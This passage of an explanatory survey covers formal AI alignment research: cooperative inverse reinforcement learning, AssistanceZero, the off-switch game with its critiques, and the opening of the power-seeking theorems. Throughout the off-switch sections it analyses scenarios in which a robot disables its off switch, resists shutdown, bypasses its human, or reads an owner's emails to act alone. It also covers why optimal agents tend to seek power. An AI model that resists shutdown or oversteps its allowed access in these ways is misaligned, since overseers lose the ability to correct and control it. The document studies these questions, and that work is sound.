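Here $\phi(\tau)$ measures how much time the path spends near each landmark, and the first term is the reward for the path. $\phi_\theta$ is what the robot would expect from someone with preferences $\theta$, so the second term penalizes paths that would mislead the robot about those preferences. The number $\eta$ sets the balance between the two terms. On a map with two good areas, the teacher visited both.

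They tested 500 random values of $\theta$ in each condition. Their main measure was regret, the reward that the robot lost by acting on its estimate of $\theta$ instead of the truth. The paper shows the results as charts, and Hadfield-Menell gives the numbers in the thesis:

| Landmarks | Demonstration | Regret | Error in the estimate of $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Teacher | 0.2 | 1.0 |
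| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Teacher | 4.3 | 13.3 |

Teaching removed nearly all the regret with three landmarks and almost three quarters with ten, although with ten the robot's estimate of $\theta$ barely improved. The robot had learned enough to do well on this map, but its remaining mistakes could matter more on another one.

No people took part, and the simulated teacher knew which algorithm the robot was running, which real users usually don't. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately efficient human. A robot learns nothing from watching a teacher it expects to behave randomly, and if it expects perfection, it can't tell apart the many preferences that lead to the same perfect path.

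### What the reviewers made of it

NIPS 2016 had more than 2,400 submissions and 3,000 reviewers, according to *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017). Four of those reviewers assessed the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, and NIPS published their comments.

Reviewer 2 found the theoretical results "quite straightforward" and some of the proofs "a bit hand wavy". Reviewer 3 thought the results were not very deep and that the paper's value depended mainly on how realistic and important the model was. Reviewer 4 doubted the paper's technical quality and novelty, called the proof of Theorem 1 "either wrong or not clear enough", and thought the proof of Theorem 3 was unsound. Reviewer 1 didn't criticize the proofs but wanted an experiment with real data.

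The reviewers were more positive about the model than about the theorems. Reviewer 2 liked the "general unifying framework and the insight it provides", and Reviewers 1 and 3 called the work novel and potentially useful. The theorems therefore probably helped by showing that the new model could produce results, and are unlikely to have won acceptance on their mathematical merits. This is partly guesswork, because the published reviews include neither scores nor the committee's reasons for accepting the paper.

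All four reviewers gave their confidence as 2, which on the scale NIPS used that year meant "read it all; understood it all reasonably well". This indicates more confidence than a 2 would on today's five-point scales. Reviewers 2 and 4 had clearly read the supplementary material too, since they criticized details in it.

Some of their objections can be settled, which is a point in favour of formalization. Reviewer 4 complained that the proof of Theorem 1 required the robot to simulate the coordinator, which it could not do because the coordinator also issues rules for the human. The proof in Hadfield-Menell's thesis deals with this because the coordinator uses only information that both players have, so each player can run a copy of it and carry out their own part.

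Reviewer 1 asked whether the office-supplies result (the review's "coffee supplier" example) depends on giving the human and the robot different abilities. It does in that example, but not in general. If the robot has the same three options as the human, matching pairs of actions are worth $4(1-\theta)$, 2 and $4\theta$ in total. The mixed pair never beats the better of the other two, so the expert is already the best teacher. In the grid experiment, however, the human steers the robot itself, and teaching still helps. It would be hard to ask such a precise question about Wiener's essay, or to answer it with a few lines of arithmetic.

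No reviewer discussed whether powerful machines might pursue the wrong objective, although the paper's introduction cites Bostrom and mentions the future of AI and its relationship to humanity. Reviewer 3 came closest, remarking that some readers might not know the story of King Midas. The reviewers reviewed it as a paper about people and robots working together and barely examined the argument that motivated it.

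Hadfield-Menell seems to have expected as much. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he said that the limits on people's ability to communicate their goals to machines partly motivated the paper, but were "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

### What the game assumes

Reviewer 2 also found it strange that both players know the distribution $\theta$ is drawn from, and suggested treating it as the robot's initial belief. The published paper kept the shared prior. The human needs to know it to teach well, because the effect of a demonstration depends on what the robot believed beforehand.

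CIRL also assumes that the human knows $\theta$ from the start. Someone who has never tried tea or coffee doesn't know which they prefer, and a robot that treats their first choice as a settled preference may misjudge what they like. Hadfield-Menell gave a similar example on AXRP, and described a later model in which people find out what they like by trying things. *The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether $\theta$ exists at all. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, there is no single utility function for the robot to discover. CIRL can't represent this possibility, because it assumes that a correct function exists and the robot is only uncertain which one it is.

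For Wiener's argument, the most important assumption is that the true $\theta$ belongs to $\Theta$. Suppose the human in the office-supplies example wants a few paperclips and no more. Extra items never count against the robot for any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, so it will make at least 90 items whatever the human demonstrates, as in Wiener's bottle factory. The designer no longer has to choose the right purpose, but still has to write down a set of purposes that includes it.

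Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, observed that a robot can recover from a prior that is off by a factor of two, but not from one that leaves out the truth. Hadfield-Menell agreed that missing features are a central problem. He gave the example of Facebook, which can measure how much people use the site but not how much they regret using it. Ryan Carey had already raised the same weakness in 2017 as an objection to the claim that such robots would accept being shut down.

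Finally, the best pair of policies is what the players could achieve if they agreed on everything in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that finding it is not the same as "solving" the game, and leave coordination to future work. The office-supplies example shows how serious this problem is. Suppose the human and robot adopt a reversed code, in which two staples mean "make paperclips" and two paperclips mean "make staples". Neither player can do better by being the only one to abandon the code, and it lowers the human's reward by at most 2 out of 92. But if the robot uses the reversed code and the human doesn't, someone who cares only about paperclips gets two of them and 90 useless staples.

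The thesis proves that a pair of policies can be stable in this way yet worse than another pair. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that plain imitation conveys less information than an agreed code but is much more robust, because it relies only on people doing roughly what they want.

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell said that CIRL is not an accurate model of the world. It was meant to identify "a related problem to the one that we're really faced with" that researchers could make progress on, in the hope that the insights would carry over. He also said that preferences, which the model treats as fixed, are in a sense "a fiction of some kind". By 2021 he was describing assistance games, the wider family of models that includes CIRL, as primarily an analytical tool. He thought that building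 current AI systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk.

These statements are much weaker than the abstract's claims. The paper ends with the hope of machines that "provably converge to the right purpose", but none of its theorems proves convergence. In the office-supplies example, the robot learns only roughly where $\theta$ lies.

### Making assistance games practical

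For years researchers could solve only very small assistance games, most with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones in a small grid. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built a much larger one in a version of Minecraft (*AssistanceZero*, ICML 2025). A human wants to build a particular house, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses.

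The researchers first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, but it failed. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best of several variants built only 7% of the house. The researchers also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the human from building.

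Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. One part of a neural network predicts which blocks belong where, another predicts the human's next action, and the system uses both predictions to plan ahead. With a simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built 3% of the house and cut those actions only to 241.

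Real players also found AssistanceZero useful. Each built the same house several times with different help and rated each assistant's helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. This is good evidence that large assistance games are solvable, but it doesn't show that they work better than reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots. The researchers didn't include that method because it was hard to apply in Minecraft.

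The experiment also makes little use of what was new in CIRL. Laidlaw and colleagues first fix a model of how people build, based partly on recordings of five players, and then train the assistant to respond to it. The simulated human doesn't plan how to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had said that the key difference between CIRL and an earlier model by Fern and colleagues was that CIRL treats the human as a player and not as part of the environment. Laidlaw and colleagues justify their simpler human model by citing the CIRL paper for the claim that an optimal human policy needs only the state and $\theta$. But in the CIRL result, that policy can also depend on the robot's belief, which the human needs to know to decide what to teach.

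For language models, they suggest treating each chat message as an action and the user's task as $\theta$, with a second language model judging whether the assistant has completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask clarifying questions, but its training would depend on the judge assessing success correctly. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains a coding assistant to leave the user with more options, without inferring the user's goal.

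Other researchers have kept modeling the human as a teacher and looked for games they can solve exactly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the human can reveal the goal in a single step, by choosing between actions that would serve the task equally well. They test the method on a simple block-building task.

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, address the coordination problem that the 2016 paper left open. Russell co-authored both papers. In the new version, the players start without a common code and play for many rounds, and the human's preferences can change from round to round. The paper gives efficient learning algorithms that eventually bring the pair's average reward to at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of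 policies would have achieved. This guarantee holds only if the human also follows one of the algorithms. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false.

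## The off-switch game: when a machine lets itself be turned off

The coffee robot blocked its off switch because its model represented the person near the switch only as a 0.1 chance of failure. In the off-switch game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give that person a reason to press it. The game uses the CIRL framework, so the robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. The paper proves that if the human is rational, this robot never loses by leaving the switch enabled. The proof is only a few lines long, and nearly all later debate has been about its assumptions.

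### Three moves

Suppose a robot is considering whether to clear out its owner's garage. If the garage is full of junk, clearing it is worth +10 to the owner. If it is full of things the owner wants to keep, clearing it is worth −10. The owner knows which it is, while the robot gives junk a probability of 0.6. Write $U$ for the value of the plan to the owner. The robot moves first and has three options:

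- **Act.** The robot disables the switch, or gets round the owner in some other way, and clears the garage. This is worth $U$.
- **Switch itself off.** Nothing happens, which is worth 0.
- **Wait.** The robot announces its plan and leaves the switch working. The owner either lets it go ahead, which is worth $U$, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational owner lets it clear out junk and stops it otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is worth 4 more because the owner prevents an average loss of 4.

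This depends on the owner pressing the switch for a reason. If the owner tossed a coin, waiting would be worth 1 on average and acting would be worth 2, so the robot should act at once, much as the coffee robot did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to lightning, which may stop the robot but carries no information about whether its plan was good.

Uncertainty about the goal would also make no difference by itself. As in the office-supplies game, a robot that can learn nothing more acts on the average value of $U$, so this one would treat clearing the garage as worth 2 and start. The off switch changes this because the owner's decision is evidence about $U$.

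### Why waiting pays

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the plan is worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

A rational human allows every plan with $U \ge 0$ and stops the rest, so $\pi(U)\,U$ is simply $\max(U, 0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least $U$ and also at least 0. The same must hold on average, so

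$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, which is the first half of the paper's Theorem 1. It is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, which is the second half. The reasoning resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never leaves someone who maximizes expected utility worse off on average.

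A robot that is certain the garage holds junk gains nothing by waiting, since acting and waiting are both worth 10. If there is any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake, acting is better. The paper proves as a corollary that waiting is optimal for a robot sure of its goal only if the human is rational. The chess robot in Omohundro's talk was also sure of its goal.

### Owners who make mistakes

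Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whatever is in the garage. Waiting is worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e,$$

which falls to 2, the value of acting, when $e$ is 0.4. Above that, the robot should disable the switch.

If the robot's probability of junk is $q$ instead of 0.6, and $q$ is at least one half, then by the same algebra the robot waits as long as $e < 1-q$. With equal stakes on both sides, this means the robot defers as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

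| Robot's probability of junk | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a rational owner | Error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues correctly stress that their result holds even for a robot that is highly confident in its plan. But such a robot gains so little by deferring to its owner that it would stop if the owner were wrong one time in fifty.

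The paper's own model of mistakes is more forgiving when little is at stake. A "noisily rational" human lets the plan go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U;\beta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $\beta$ measures how noisy the human is. With $\beta$ at 5, the human approves a plan worth +10 about 88% of the time and a plan worth +1 only 55% of the time. As $\beta$ approaches zero the human becomes rational, and as it grows the human's choices become coin tosses.

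The paper also assumes that the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Theorem 2 then gives

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

$C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the robot's expected loss if those overrulings were random. The first term is the benefit from the fact that they aren't random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty, $\sigma^2$, and with $\pi'$, which measures how steeply the chance of approval rises as plans get better.

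A Gaussian belief with the same mean and spread as the garage example has $\mu = 2$ and $\sigma \approx 9.8$. With a rational owner, the two terms are 3.83 and 0.84, so waiting is worth about 3 more than acting. The machine stops deferring when $\beta$ reaches about 24, where the owner wrongly rejects a plan worth +10 about 40% of the time. That error rate is very close to the simpler example's limit of $e = 0.4$, which suggests that how often the owner errs matters more than the exact model of the errors.

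The paper's example of a case where deference should end is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it is supposed to do and the toddler has little idea, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) considered the Gaussian belief and the particular noise formula unrealistic. They also thought the analysis was not properly game-theoretic, because game theory assumes rational players and the human in the model was not rational. They instead treat a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal. The robot's choice then depends on only five numbers, whatever the shape of its beliefs: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the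 chance that the human judges correctly in each case.

An owner can mistakenly approve a bad plan or stop a good one. If the owner never stops a good plan, waiting is no worse than acting, even if the owner approves every bad plan. In that case, the objection keeps the original conclusion and extends it to more cases. The robot has a reason to disable its switch only if the owner might stop a good plan.

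Wängberg and colleagues' main theorem contains a misprint. The printed formula uses the chance that the human is right about a bad plan where it should use the chance that they are wrong. With the numbers from the garage example, it gives waiting for a rational owner a value of 2 instead of 6. Their proof has the correct version. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a similar mistake in the proof sketch for the robot that is certain, where they swap the cases of good and bad plans. Neither error affects the results, and both are easy to correct.

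### How much doubt, and how much obedience

Making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where a designer programs a robot for unknown customers. The designer knows how customers' preferences vary, and the robot gets a noisy reading of what its own customer wants. The robot created the most value when its uncertainty matched what a correct calculation from the evidence would give. Extra uncertainty reduced that value, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. The robot has to pick a plan before it can ask about it, and it picks worse plans when it ignores good evidence.

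Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, questioned whether deference is the right aim. Dragan and Russell are also co-authors, so this is largely the original team revising its position. They point out that the off-switch paper treated the robot's uncertainty in the abstract, whereas a real robot would have to learn what people want from their behaviour. In their model, a human gives an order at every step and the robot decides whether to follow it. They prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its best estimate of the human's preferences, does at least as well as one that always obeys. The best robot obeys every order only if the human is rational.

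In the garage example, the robot can learn enough from one approval to stop deferring to its owner. Suppose the owner is wrong 20% of the time and approves the robot's plan once. By Bayes' rule, the robot's probability that the contents are junk rises from 60% to about 86%. The robot now has about a 14% chance of being wrong, which is lower than the owner's 20%, so it would clear a second garage of similar things without asking.

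If the robot's model is right, this is good for the owner. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models were wrong. Robots that tracked irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Robots that were missing features people cared about obeyed too little, and sometimes did worse than if they had simply followed orders. The researchers therefore recommend erring toward models with too many features rather than too few.

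The paper also proposes a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its own model would have led it to do the same. If the model often favors a different action, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots whose models lacked features and did not hurt the others in the long run. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

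### A robot that can find out for itself

In the off-switch game, the robot can get information only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone.

Suppose the robot can find out what is in the garage by reading the owner's old emails, which lowers the payoff by $c$. Disabling the switch, reading the emails and then doing the right thing is worth $6-c$. Waiting for an owner who errs with probability $e$ is still worth $6-10e$. The robot therefore disables its switch whenever $c$ is less than $10e$. If the owner is wrong 5% of the time, the robot disables its switch whenever $c$ is below 0.5, although deferring to this owner was better by a wide margin in the original game.

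The best-known version of this objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital. It describes an AI with three candidate goals. While pursuing one of them, the AI sees its programmers walk towards the shutdown button and concludes that one of the other two must be right. If those two conflict, hedging between them may be worse than shutting down and letting people who know the right goal pursue it. But if the AI expects that it can learn the right goal by studying people, it has a reason to resist shutdown, because it would do better still to learn that goal and then pursue it itself.

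Arbital argues that designers could not prevent this by making the AI believe that it can't learn the goal from people. On its account, the AI defers only if it believes that people's actions reflect the right goal, and if they do, the AI can learn the goal by watching them.

A good reply to part of this is that a robot with sound beliefs resists shutdown only when shutdown would, on average, be worse for its owner. Arbital largely accepts this, saying that if a prior reliably led an AI to the right values, alignment would reduce to building an AI with that prior. The worry is about AIs that learn the wrong values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, and is uncertain only about the colour. It could ask people endless questions and defer to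 all their answers without ever doubting that it should make paperclips. The blog presents the disagreement as one between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Theorem 1 compares the robot's options using the robot's own beliefs, so it guarantees a good outcome for the human only if those beliefs are accurate. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which they aren't. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky action at either 2 or 54. This robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average by 2.5.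 The other 95% can raise it by at most 1.9, so the human loses on average with any strategy.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot values shutdown at 0 and the risky action at 2 or more. To this robot, a human who asks it to shut down is simply mistaken. Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Hard-wiring obedience to the shutdown command.** The human can now order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if the robot can steer around the situations in which the command works, a faulty one does so.
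- **Rewarding the robot for shutting down.** Working robots now shut down too, and nobody gains anything.
- **Paying the robot exactly what it expects to lose by shutting down.** This works if avoiding the button costs the robot a little, and fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the button.

Carey also found a flaw in Milli and colleagues' test. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one might predict every order correctly, pass the test, and then perform the bad action every time.

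Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, two other critics of the off-switch result, note in discussing this objection that any method can fail if engineers build it wrongly. But people need an off switch most when something else has already gone wrong, so a guarantee that holds only when the reward function and prior are free of errors covers the situations in which the switch matters least. Carey would prefer a robot with a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify, works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong, and gives the robot no incentive to remove it. He thought CIRL could probably describe such a system.

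*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) later made the requirements more exact, proving that a CIRL robot shuts down when it should under four conditions, including that the robot knows what the human has observed and that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the earlier exchange as a debate over whether a CIRL robot's behaviour is a feature, as Milli and colleagues thought, or a bug, as Carey did. Both sides could accept all the mathematics, because Milli and colleagues' theorems assume a correct model and Carey's examples assume a faulty one.

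### When the human knows less than the robot

In the original game, the owner knows exactly what the plan is worth, and the robot knows nothing that the owner doesn't. But a powerful AI system might know far more than the people overseeing it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets each player see only part of the situation. The paper, which Russell also co-authored, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025.

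In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. The code may be of an old or a new type, and the computer may run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. All four combinations are equally likely. The human knows the version and the assistant knows the type of code. Running the code is worth:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

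If the assistant always asks first, its question doesn't reveal which code it has. A rational human with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code on that version has an average payoff of −1, and one with version 2.0 agrees. The average payoff of this policy is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. A human who gets a question then knows that the code is new, and still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. This raises the average payoff to 1.75, and Garber and colleagues find that no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though both players are rational and want the same thing.

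Communication can fix this if there is enough of it. An assistant that can report which code it has can leave every decision to the human, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal whenever the assistant can pass on everything it sees. But partial remedies can make the assistant wait less. In some games that Garber and colleagues construct, allowing the assistant one more possible message takes it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting. In a variant of the file example, telling the human the full version number instead of just the first digit makes the assistant ask less often, although the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

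Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the human can be a problem even when it raises the human's payoff, because the payoffs in a model may leave out some of what people care about. That is a fair answer, but it brings back the problem of a wrong reward function, which the game had assumed away. They say they don't know how often situations like their examples arise in practice, but they do show that having a rational human with the same goals isn't enough to guarantee that the machine will defer.

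### The decision theory behind the proof

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), a philosophy paper, challenges the model's assumptions about the robot. Good's theorem about free information, which the off-switch paper uses as its analogy, requires an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. A designer might reasonably want a robot that gives extra weight to worst cases, or one that doesn't assign a precise probability to every question, but both kinds of agent sometimes prefer to avoid free information. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a sophisticated robot should assign some probability to updating incorrectly. Neth argues that however small this probability is, there are situations where the robot should refuse information.

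Neth also shows that a standard robot may not defer. In the example, a robot books hotels for someone called Alice and thinks a particular booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants, because the robot misheard or because she is deceiving herself, the robot does better to book without asking. As in the garage table, a confident robot has little to gain by asking.

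Neth's more original point is that deferring is different from learning. The off-switch paper calls its reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem about information, but a robot that defers has to do what the human says, whereas someone who has learned something can still choose freely. If the garage owner is wrong 45% of the time, deferring is worth 1.5. A robot that hears the owner's answer and then decides for itself gets 2, the same as for acting at once, because even after a "no" it still thinks the garage is more likely to hold junk. This robot never refuses to hear the owner's answer, but it acts whatever the answer is.

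Neth answers the objection that such cases may be rare by arguing that one irreversible mistake could be catastrophic and that misleading signals are common in ordinary life. Neth agrees with another objection, that a robot *should* overrule people who are probably wrong, as long as the robot's prior is reasonable. But the game was meant to avoid the need to specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard.

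Asking may also lower the robot's utility, which the original game leaves out. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, show that a robot can come to resist correction after small changes to any of three assumptions: that the game happens once, that the human is rational, and that asking for feedback loses no utility. If interrupting its owner lowers the garage robot's utility by more than 4, the robot should go ahead without asking. If it is 99% sure that something is junk, a loss above 0.1 is enough. A busy owner might well prefer not to be interrupted over something so small, so Freedman and Gleave suggest treating deference as a matter of degree.

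### Where the uncertainty comes from

Freedman and Gleave write, "Where there's a proof there's also an assumption". Each of these critics could change one assumption and work out what the robot would then do. In the informal dispute over switching off dangerous machines, neither side had to say how often the person at the switch would be wrong, what the machine knew or what would be lost by asking. The off-switch paper suggested some of the later work by listing repeated interaction and misspecified models as topics for future research.

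The most important assumption is that the robot's initial belief about $U$ is the same probability distribution that $U$ is drawn from. The robot therefore starts with the right amount of doubt about the right thing. Even in the experiment with customers, the designer knows the true distribution from market research and writes the robot's uncertainty into its program. Neither theorem covers how a machine might acquire such a belief through training.

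"The Off-Switch Game" concludes in its abstract that "giving machines an appropriate level of uncertainty about their objectives leads to safer designs". The game supports this conclusion for a machine that already has such uncertainty and acts on it rationally, but it doesn't show how to give a machine that uncertainty. A trained neural network may not contain a probability distribution over human preferences for a designer to adjust, and Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like maximizing expected utility.

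Later versions mostly keep this gap. Milli and colleagues' robot learns from people, but only within a set of possible preferences that someone else has written down. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot working with an imperfectly rational human will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. It advises against building AI with machine learning models that don't account for uncertainty. But it assumes that both players know the prior, and leaves the effect of choosing a different prior to future work.

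The game therefore replaced the problem of making a machine accept shutdown with the problem of making it suitably uncertain about what people want. This is progress if the second problem is easier, which it may be. Arbital, though otherwise sceptical, suggests that describing how to learn human values could be much simpler than writing the values down. The theorem can't establish which problem is easier, or explain why a particular trained system waits for approval. The system might be uncertain what people want, or its training might merely have rewarded waiting.

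## The power-seeking theorems: definitions, results and proof idea

The off-switch game models one robot with one kind of goal, whereas Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalize the thesis for one means to those goals, power, which they define as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, optimal policies for most reward functions keep options open. This tendency comes from the layout of the environment, so the agent doesn't need a human-like urge to dominate.

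### A robot with four places to end up

Suppose a robot starts in a lobby. It can shut down at once, or it can go into a hallway and from there enter a kitchen, an office or a laboratory. It can't leave any of these three rooms once it has entered, and it can't restart once it is off, so *off* and the three rooms are terminal states. In this model, a robot in a terminal state keeps collecting that state's reward forever, so a robot whose goal is to be off can earn a high reward by shutting down.

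If the robot maximizes its average reward over an endless run, only the rewards of the four terminal states matter, because it passes through the lobby and hallway at most once each. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these states. In six of them, *off* gets the highest reward and the robot should shut down. In the other 18, one of the rooms gets the highest reward and the robot should stay on.

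The theorems extend this count to much larger environments, which requires a general way to list an agent's options, compare two lists, and count reward functions.

### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues describe each option by how often it takes the agent to each state. Following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ gives the visit distribution

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}],$$

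where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. With a discount factor of 0.9, two of the robot's options from the lobby look like this:

| Plan | Lobby | Hallway | Kitchen | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Go to the kitchen | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 |

Each row adds up to 10, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$. A plan's value is the sum of the numbers in its row, each multiplied by the reward for that state. The table contains no rewards, so it describes what the robot can do before anyone has chosen its goal.

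Write $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ for the most an agent can earn from state $s$ under reward function $R$. A natural first measure of power is the average of this value over some probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions. Turner and colleagues make two corrections to it:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

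The definition subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the agent is already there and cannot control that reward. It also rescales the result, because the total number of discounted visits grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and the average value would usually grow with it. Without the current step, the discounted visits add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns the total into an average reward per future step.

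Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A robot that is off can only stay off, so its POWER is the average of one draw, 0.5. A robot in the hallway can choose the best of three rooms, so its POWER is the average of the highest of three draws, 0.75. Neither value depends on the discount rate.

The kitchen also has a POWER of 0.5. A robot that has reached its favourite room has no more options than one that is off, even if its reward there is high. POWER differs from the ordinary meaning of "power" because it measures open options, not wealth or control over others. An action "seeks" more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

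Information-theoretic empowerment, an older measure, is closer to a simple count of places. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of distinct observations an agent could bring about in $n$ steps. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of $n$ is arbitrary, and that two states can have the same empowerment even if one gives the agent more control over the route.

But POWER depends heavily on $\mathcal{D}$. If the only reward function under consideration rewards being off, then *off* has the highest POWER of any state. To prove a theorem about power in general, we have to avoid choosing a particular $\mathcal{D}$.

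### What "more options" and "most" mean

A set of options A contains a copy of a set B if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in B into an option in A. For example, the hallway has three possible long-run outcomes, one of which is ending up in the kitchen. Swapping *off* with *kitchen* turns "end up off" into "end up in the kitchen", so the hallway's outcomes contain a copy of the single outcome of shutting down. That single outcome doesn't contain a copy of the hallway's outcomes, because swapping states can't turn three different outcomes into one.

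"Most" is a count over permutations. Take any reward function, keep its list of rewards, and assign them to the states in every possible order. The resulting family is the reward function's *orbit*. To say that $B$ is optimal at least as often as $A$ for most reward functions means that, in every orbit,

$$\#\{R' : B \text{ beats } A\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' : A \text{ beats } B\}.$$

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which each member of the orbit has one ballot. They count distributions over reward functions the same way, so they don't need to choose a single $\mathcal{D}$.

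A tied vote satisfies the inequality, which makes the claim weaker than it sounds. For example, a reward function that assigns the same reward everywhere produces only ties. When one side has strictly more options of the relevant kind, the paper also proves that the reverse inequality fails, so at least one orbit has a clear majority. But the claim is stronger than it sounds in that the inequality has to hold in every orbit, whatever rewards are on the list. The vote gives each permutation equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others.

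### The two results

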